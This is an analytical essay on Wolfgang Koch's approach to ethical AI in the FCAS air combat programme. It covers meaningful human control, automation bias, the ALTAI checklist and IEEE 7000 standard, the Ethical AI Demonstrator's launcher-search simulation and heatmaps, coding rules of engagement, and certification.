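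Baudissin's leadership philosophy, Innere Führung (roughly "leadership from within"), is meant to reconcile an effective army with a democratic constitution. Superiors set the goal, the time and the means, and subordinates decide how to proceed and report back. Koch argues that digitalisation in defence can succeed only if it follows this philosophy. *Citizens in Uniform or German Warriors* (2021), an article on the Bundeswehr's leadership culture, notes that people invoke Innere Führung almost reflexively in all kinds of crises, which some may see as overestimating its reach. The German armed forces already accept the demand Koch takes from Innere Führung, but the philosophy doesn't specify what engineers should build.

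Koch's 2022 article for lawyers quotes Baudissin's view from 1954 that highly technical combat requires people at many lower levels to see and bear responsibility. This view may count against fast automation, because automated engagement tends to move decisions away from soldiers in the battle, towards the commander who switches on the system and the engineers who designed it years earlier.

### Rival readings of meaningful human control

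The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons around 2013 through the British organisation Article 36. Governments have never agreed on how much control it requires. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only after a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless a supervisor stops it.

Koch thinks the concept must be wider than either arrangement. He regards "accountable responsibility" as more fundamental and holds that fully automated weapons may be justifiable, even necessary, in some situations. The 2020 paper limited this to "well-defined situations" but did not list them. Two years later he added that the design must always guarantee that "a distinct 'somebody' is responsible". In his article for lawyers, he argues that even when people are too slow to react, they remain involved because they decide to use the machine and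 have designed it so that its use is responsible.

This conflicts with the defence ministry's 2016 aviation strategy, which required that operators of unmanned aircraft be able to intervene immediately at all times. Koch called such formulations "misleading" and asked for more specific wording. His view fits more easily with the programme of the coalition that took office in 2021, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely removed from human control". Hardly any weapon would meet that description, because people design and launch them. The Franco-German proposal at the UN the same year, to renounce weapons entirely outside human command, is similarly open to interpretation.

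Koch prefers "automation" to "autonomy" because a machine has no will, and he uses the term to include full automation. He and Keisinger reject autonomous weapons, which they describe as weapons that supposedly define and attack targets without any human intervention. But a fully automated weapon may do much the same once someone has switched it on. Koch could therefore support a ban on "autonomous" weapons and still defend some of the weapons that campaigners want to prohibit.

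The UN talks in Geneva have had no easy way to settle such differences, because the expert group there works by consensus and a single state can block a text. In 2023 states asked the group to formulate elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, scheduled for November 2026.

A requirement that a human approve each attack is easier to verify than Koch's proposal. A log can record who approved an attack and when, whereas almost any manufacturer could claim that its design allows for responsible use. Approval also gives someone a last chance to notice a school bus before the attack.

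But approval alone may not give a person much control. *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, a position paper from the Fraunhofer group for defence and security (VVS), requires "effective control", meaning that a person can understand and judge the whole situation. Simply answering yes or no to an AI system's proposal doesn't qualify. The paper also argues that nobody could fight off a large drone swarm by selecting each target individually.

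Critics of military AI have a similar doubt. *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, questions whether control can involve more than pressing a green or red button at the last second. It treats the rhetoric of "responsible AI" as an evasive manoeuvre by major powers, militaries and the arms industry. Koch concludes that control must begin earlier because pressing a button is a weak form of control, while these critics conclude that people may not be able to control such weapons at all.

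Fraunhofer VVS also discourages autonomous systems that target humans directly, which would be a clearer limit than Koch's. He asked the working group to distinguish attacks on machines from attacks on people, but his 2022 paper discusses a probability threshold above which a system may classify a target as a combatant.

### Responsibility without control

Naming a responsible person doesn't give that person any control. Suppose an engineer sets a recognition threshold in 2038, an official certifies the software in 2039, and a commander switches it on in 2041. The system then mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and attacks it. All three people did their jobs, and none of them could have stopped the attack at the last second. Koch's papers assign responsibility to every level from research to combat and also require a distinct "somebody", but they don't explain how to choose that person.

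The law can hold people liable for things they don't control. In *Verantwortung und Haftung für „Künstliche Intelligenz“ zwischen Recht und Technik*, Kaesling (2022) points out that German law makes animal owners liable for certain damage without proof of fault, because animals behave in ways people can't fully control. She asks whether AI poses a comparable danger. A similar rule for AI would compensate victims, but it wouldn't make an attack a human decision. Koch considers liability insufficient in military operations.

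Koch's main reply is that anyone responsible for a technology must also be able to control it, and that using technically uncontrollable technology is "immoral per se". *Information Fusion for Defence* (2024), his essay for fusion researchers, repeats the demand that human decision makers keep full superiority of information, decision-making and action.

This demand is difficult to meet at high speed, because a person who is too slow to react doesn't have full superiority at the moment of attack. Koch could answer that the commander has full superiority over the mission as a whole, having chosen the area, time and permitted targets beforehand. This answer works for the frigate that switches on its missile defence at sea, because the commander can foresee fairly well what will approach. It works much less well over a road with civilian traffic, where relevant facts may appear only after the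 decision.

A commander may also feel less responsible because the machine has checked so much. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute in Honolulu, warns that leaders may treat machine outputs as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and formal checks can make killing feel technically authorised rather than a personal responsibility. Koch's reflective and normative assistance would supply such scores and checks. In 2020 he warned of users who subordinate themselves to a machine and refuse to bear responsibility, but he expects well-designed assistance to reduce this danger.

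### Over-trust in machine advice

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they can see evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. A reliable system can make this worse, because an operator who has checked 98 correct proposals has little reason to look closely at the next one. Koch's 2022 paper lists blind trust among the general problems of automated systems, along with the opposite problem of not using them at all. He doesn't consider either specific to AI.

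Reflective assistance could help by pointing out a doubtful sensor reading. But that warning also comes from a machine, and an operator who sees no warning may take that as proof that the proposal is right. Koch wants systems that keep users alert and show them how they arrived at their proposals. He wrote for the Heinrich Böll Foundation that AI must not "dumb down" its users. But neither that essay nor the 2020 and 2022 papers report a test of whether such a design works.

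### The view of the person

Koch's argument rests on a view of human beings that many people reject. He holds that free will is the decisive cause of human action and, following Aristotle, that persons carry their purpose within themselves. The 2020 paper rules out basing digital assistance on the view that humans are stimulus-response machines or on the poststructuralist idea of the "death of the subject".

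Someone who believes that the brain is a physical system can still hold an officer responsible for an unlawful attack. Many philosophers think that responsibility requires only the ability to understand reasons and act on them, and courts convict people without first settling the question of free will. Koch's practical proposals would still make sense under this weaker requirement, since an operator needs to know about a faulty sensor whatever the right theory of the mind is. Fraunhofer VVS avoids tying the terms "reason", "will" and "responsibility" to particular schools of thought, to reach the broadest possible consensus.

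Koch answers that how a society views the person has consequences. In the 2021 article he cites the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that nothing shaped the law of an age as decisively as its image of man. A society that sees people as inferior information processors may eventually let machines replace their judgement. This is a reason to care about how we view people, but it doesn't show that Koch's own view is the only safe one. He comes closer to a view others could share when he notes that the cardinal virtues appear under different names in most cultures.

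## The Ethical AI Demonstrator and the search for technical requirements

Koch's argument implies that engineers must turn ethical demands into specifications they can implement and test. The working group first looked for an existing method in an EU checklist, then in an engineering standard. It also supported building a simulation, the FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator.

### The EU checklist

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) comes from an independent expert group that advised the European Commission. The version that Airbus used has 131 questions in seven categories. The slides for the April 2021 meeting, FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), include questions about whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether its developers keep surveying users to see if they understand its decisions.

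*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by Azzano, Boria and seven colleagues at Airbus, begins by listing eight uses of AI in the project. It describes three as fairly harmless: cyber security, operator training and cutting the cost of maintenance and logistics. Others, such as target recognition and weapon aiming, could become critical without enough human control.

They then applied ALTAI to target recognition, but used only two of its seven categories, transparency and accountability. About 90% of the questions in those two categories were "totally applicable", but the paper's summary describes this as "full applicability". They left the categories on human oversight and technical robustness for later, although these matter most when a wrong output could lead to an attack.

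The 90% figure also supports the objection by critics in the working group that the list fitted Facebook just as well. Engineers can't use a question that applies to every AI system to work out how a target recogniser should differ from a news feed. They can answer "yes" to the question about audits and still not know how many false alarms are acceptable. According to the minutes published by FCAS Forum, the critics wanted the group to decide the human's role first and then give engineers the resulting requirements in a kind of "ethics roadmap".

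The Airbus paper is more useful on risks. It warns that faster decisions may escalate a fight because each side sees its window of opportunity shrinking. It also recommends a conservative attitude to autonomy in weapons. The European Defence Agency (2025) devotes a section of its white paper on AI in defence to the Airbus paper.

### The IEEE 7000 standard and GhostPlay

Spiekermann argues that lists of values overlook what is ethically relevant in a particular case. The IEEE 7000 standard, published in September 2021, instead prescribes a process for finding the values at stake in one system. Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023), in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr’s “Innere Führung”*, explain it with an imaginary example, a retired Gepard anti-aircraft tank that AI operates without a crew. The process has roughly five steps:

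1. **Define the system and its setting.** A Gepard at a demonstration affects few people. In combat it affects soldiers and civilians on both sides. The team also decides whether to examine the tank's sensors and data suppliers.
2. **Collect values.** The people affected, or their representatives, consider the tank's consequences, the duties it touches and its influence on character. They might ask, for example, whether commanders would grow careless with a tank that has no crew to lose.
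3. **Group and rank them.** A specialist called a value lead sorts the answers under core values such as human dignity and records who said what. The manufacturer's economic interests count in the ranking too.
4. **Write testable requirements.** Suppose an officer insists that a person must authorise fire. The display might then show the probability that the target is legitimate, a countdown of how long firing would still be useful, and a button.
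5. **Look for threats to each requirement.** If the countdown could be wrong on unfamiliar data, developers have to test it on such data.

Unlike a checklist, this approach lets an auditor trace the button back to the officer's demand. But the technical requirement leaves out much of what the officer demanded. Engineers can test whether the countdown is accurate, but that doesn't show whether the person pressing the button understood the situation. The countdown might even hurry that person into firing.

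Hofstetter and Verbovszky wrote the study within GhostPlay, a Bundeswehr-funded project that develops AI for fast defence decisions. GhostPlay's team interviewed ten officers, not a representative sample. All ten supported the use of AI. The officers' conditions included realistic training, quality assurance and the freedom to decide whether to use the system at all. All ten also held that only the military leader who uses the AI is responsible. One said that nobody could trace responsibility back to a developer who had programmed the system five years earlier. Koch, by contrast, assigns responsibility to every level from research to combat.

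The study maintains that the standard applies to defence in its entirety, but also reports that the standards body's vote on this question was very close. Hofstetter is GhostPlay's value lead and co-manages the firm 21strategies, so she has a professional interest in the method. The uncrewed Gepard is imaginary, so the example can't show that the process would improve a real weapon. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* mentions successful tests by BMW and UNICEF, but these were civilian.

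The working group's minutes for March 2023, from FCAS Forum, note that the standard might not fully apply to FCAS, partly because the IEEE first conceived it for non-military uses. The minutes mention other reasons but do not list them.

Some likely reasons follow from the ten principles in Koch's slides for that meeting, *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* (2023). Under these principles, developers should consult critical stakeholders, publish their value priorities, avoid partners whose products they can't inspect and be willing to drop an investment on ethical grounds. But an arms project has secrets, and the civilians most at risk live in a future war zone that nobody can name yet. The standard also applies to one system at a time, whereas the AI in FCAS would be spread across aircraft, drones and the combat cloud. According to FCAS Forum, in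 October 2022 the group considered helping to shape a more suitable standard in the same series.

### The simulated search for a launcher

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes the simulation. Three of the seven developers worked at FKIE, three at Airbus and one at DMI Solutions. Koch did not co-write the paper, but he had published a design for the demonstrator a year earlier.

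The user controls an uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of the main force and looks for the SA-22 "Greyhound", a Russian air defence system on a heavy four-axle truck. The SA-22 carries twelve missiles and is ready to fire about five minutes after it stops. From then on, it needs only four to six seconds between detecting a target and launching. Many civilian trucks and some of the user's own army trucks look similar, and a tarpaulin may cover the missiles.

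In FCAS Forum's October 2021 slides, *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, the launchers protect an electrical substation near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. Two of the four SA-22 batteries drive into the area during the mission while two military convoys pass through. The user has to judge as many vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the aircraft and shoots it down.

Airbus supplied a simulated video and a recogniser that marks suspected launchers in it. The user confirms or rejects each one, or marks it for further investigation. In April 2021 the group saw the first sketch, on slides also titled *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), with buttons that read "engage", "ignore" and "review". In the later version the user identifies a vehicle rather than attacking it, which leaves out the hardest decision. When members asked about telling military from civilian targets, the developers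 answered that the AI only helped with classification.

They also told the group that the air force considers it hopeless to look for these vehicles without AI. Human review is still useful, since checking a truck that the software has marked is easier than finding it in a wide landscape. But users depend on the software for every launcher they don't notice themselves.

Airbus delivered the recogniser as a "black box", so the developers needed an explanation method that didn't require access to its inner workings. They chose LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. It hides different patches of an image, runs each altered version through the recogniser and records how the result changes. It then uses these results to build a simple model that is accurate only for images very close to the original. A heatmap shows the user which patches mattered most.

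In the 2022 design, Koch also wanted users to be able to bring in data from other sensors, see which sensor had "tipped the scales" and each sensor's confidence level, and have software check the target against the rules of engagement. The 2023 paper describes only the video, the recogniser's detections and the heatmap.

### How often a warning is right

The October slides label four suspected launchers with confidence values between 62% and 83%. Members of the group asked what such a value means for an operator. The question is hard to answer, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

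Suppose there are 100 trucks in the area and 4 of them are launchers. The recogniser finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other trucks. On average this gives:

- correct flags: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8
- wrong flags: 0.05 × 96 = 4.8
- share of flags that are correct: 3.8 / (3.8 + 4.8) ≈ 44%

More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the recogniser judges 95% of the trucks correctly. If 40 of the 100 trucks were launchers, the same recogniser would produce 38 correct flags and 3 wrong ones, so about 93% of its flags would be correct. A confidence value is therefore reliable only if the developers have calibrated it for the mix of vehicles on the ground, and nobody knows that mix exactly before a mission.

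A heatmap can help with some wrong flags. If it highlights a shadow, or wheels that any heavy truck has, the user has a good reason to reject the flag. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the purpose of explanations as helping people notice when a recommendation may be incorrect.

But suppose the recogniser wrongly flags a construction truck as a launcher, and the heatmap highlights a long tube on the truck's back. The tube did lead to the result, and a user would expect to see one on a launcher, so the accurate explanation makes the wrong flag more convincing. The April slides raised the related question of whether the highlighted features cause the result or only correlate with it, but even a feature that causes the result may not show what the truck is.

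The heatmap also comes from the same image as the flag, so it contains no new measurement of the truck. A user who treats it as independent evidence makes much the same mistake as a computer that counts one radar report twice.

Suppose a second sensor, an independent receiver that listens for the launcher's radar, has the same error rates as the recogniser. If the user keeps only the flags that both support, about 3.6 correct flags and 0.2 wrong ones remain, so roughly 94% are correct. The user would also miss more launchers, especially if crews switch off their radars. Still, the improvement is a strong argument for the sensor queries in Koch's design.

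Neither a heatmap nor a second check of the flags helps with a launcher that the recogniser has missed, because a user who reviews only flags has no prompt to look for it. If there are four launchers and the recogniser has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it will miss at least one in about 19% of searches.

### Time to decide

At the April 2021 meeting, a participant the minutes don't name objected that a pilot would hardly ever have 30 seconds for a decision, and that three to five seconds was more usual. In the example above, the recogniser flags about nine trucks. At 30 seconds each, nine decisions take four and a half minutes, almost as long as an SA-22 needs to get ready to fire. At four seconds each, they take 36 seconds, which is hardly enough to enlarge every image and study a heatmap.

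Participants at the meeting answered that the system must give operators more time by collecting and processing information earlier, for instance from satellites. They also expected that flying the aircraft would no longer be a pilot's main task in FCAS, which would free attention for such decisions.

This is a sensible answer for the substation and for stationary launchers, but it is less reliable for the batteries that move during the mission. If the system identifies a launcher ten minutes before the decision, its tracker has to follow that truck until then. When the launcher passes a convoy, the tracker may confuse two vehicles and label the wrong one a launcher. The display would therefore need to show how old an identification is and how likely it is that the track still belongs to the same vehicle. Engineers could implement and test this requirement with methods from Koch's own field.

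### Coding the rules of engagement

In his 2022 paper, which draws on comments by Tassilo Singer, Koch also considers how far software could check compliance with the rules of engagement. Some rules are easy to code, such as a zone in which the system may not operate. Koch thinks software could also apply the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, using a probability threshold below which the system could not attack automatically. He points out that military reports already assign probabilities to words: "possibly" means less than 30%, "likely" 30 to 90% and "probable" more than 90%.

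The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software might estimate how many people live next to a launcher, but it has no formula for how many deaths destroying the launcher would justify. Koch sees no technical solution for such value judgements at present.

Koch acknowledges that a threshold also contains a value judgement, and notes that it might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. A 98% threshold would have that result if the probabilities were accurate and every target only just passed. At 90%, where "probable" begins, the number could reach ten.

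Members had already disagreed about this in October 2021. According to FCAS Forum, one legal comment was that rules of engagement never set a clear percentage, and that the person who acts has to be sure and is legally responsible. The reply from an operator's point of view was that soldiers always decide on probabilities, with or without AI, and can never be certain in fog or under stress.

The operator is right, and a written threshold at least lets lawyers and parliaments see the error rate and object to it. But a soldier who is 90% sure can often wait for a better view, while software with a fixed threshold attacks as soon as its confidence score is high enough. A better rule would require another look whenever waiting is safe, which is also closer to the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

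Koch suggests starting with an assistant that handles the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person. The assistant might take over more as operators come to trust it. He also calls for realistic tests and independent audits. Their results would be a better reason to expand the assistant's role than trust, which can grow while the error rate stays the same.

### Tests and certification

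In the 2022 design, users were to search for vehicles both with and without AI support. This comparison could have shown whether the tool lowers the error rate or creates new errors, a question from the October 2021 meeting. The demonstrator's interface records users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no results. Their paper doesn't give the number of users, their error rates or the time they took.

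In March 2023 Koch and Grohs presented version 2.0 of the demonstrator and proposed an extension that would collect feedback from the German air force. There is no public record of a trial with operators since then, or of any use of the demonstrator after 2023. It lets people experience the problem of judging an AI system's proposals, but it has not tested a solution.

That is close to what its developers promised in 2023, when they offered it as a contribution to discussion. The original aim was higher. In *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, Fraunhofer FKIE announced that it would work with former fighter pilots and lay the foundations for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

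A useful trial could be fairly simple, with some operators searching without AI, some with the recogniser alone and some with both the recogniser and the heatmap, under both 4-second and 30-second limits. The researchers would count the harmless trucks each group confirmed and the launchers it missed. If the heatmap made operators equally more likely to accept correct and wrong flags, it would have raised their trust without improving their judgement.

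Other developers rely on similar features. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from Fraunhofer IOSB and the sensor maker HENSOLDT, describes a system that monitors the perimeter of a military camp. The system highlights suspicious movements, requires the user to acknowledge each report with a click, and logs every click. This is meant to ensure that people make informed decisions. The log would help investigators reconstruct an incident, but a click doesn't show that the user made an informed decision, or even read the report.

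AI is also difficult to certify. According to Koch's slides on standardisation, developers usually specify what a product should do, derive technical requirements and check the product against them, but it is "very difficult" to specify an AI system's behaviour in any detail. Developers train a recogniser on examples because nobody can write down how an SA-22 looks from every angle and under every tarpaulin.

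Koch therefore expects certifiers to concentrate on the development process, with explanation methods as one of their tools. Heatmaps may be more useful for this than in the cockpit, since an engineer can spend an hour on an image that a pilot sees for four seconds. The slides also mention a newer approach in which developers must show that a product fulfils its purpose, has no harmful side effects and works correctly in predictable operating conditions. It is hard to guarantee that a recogniser will work correctly in war, because an enemy who learns what it looks for will start to hide it.
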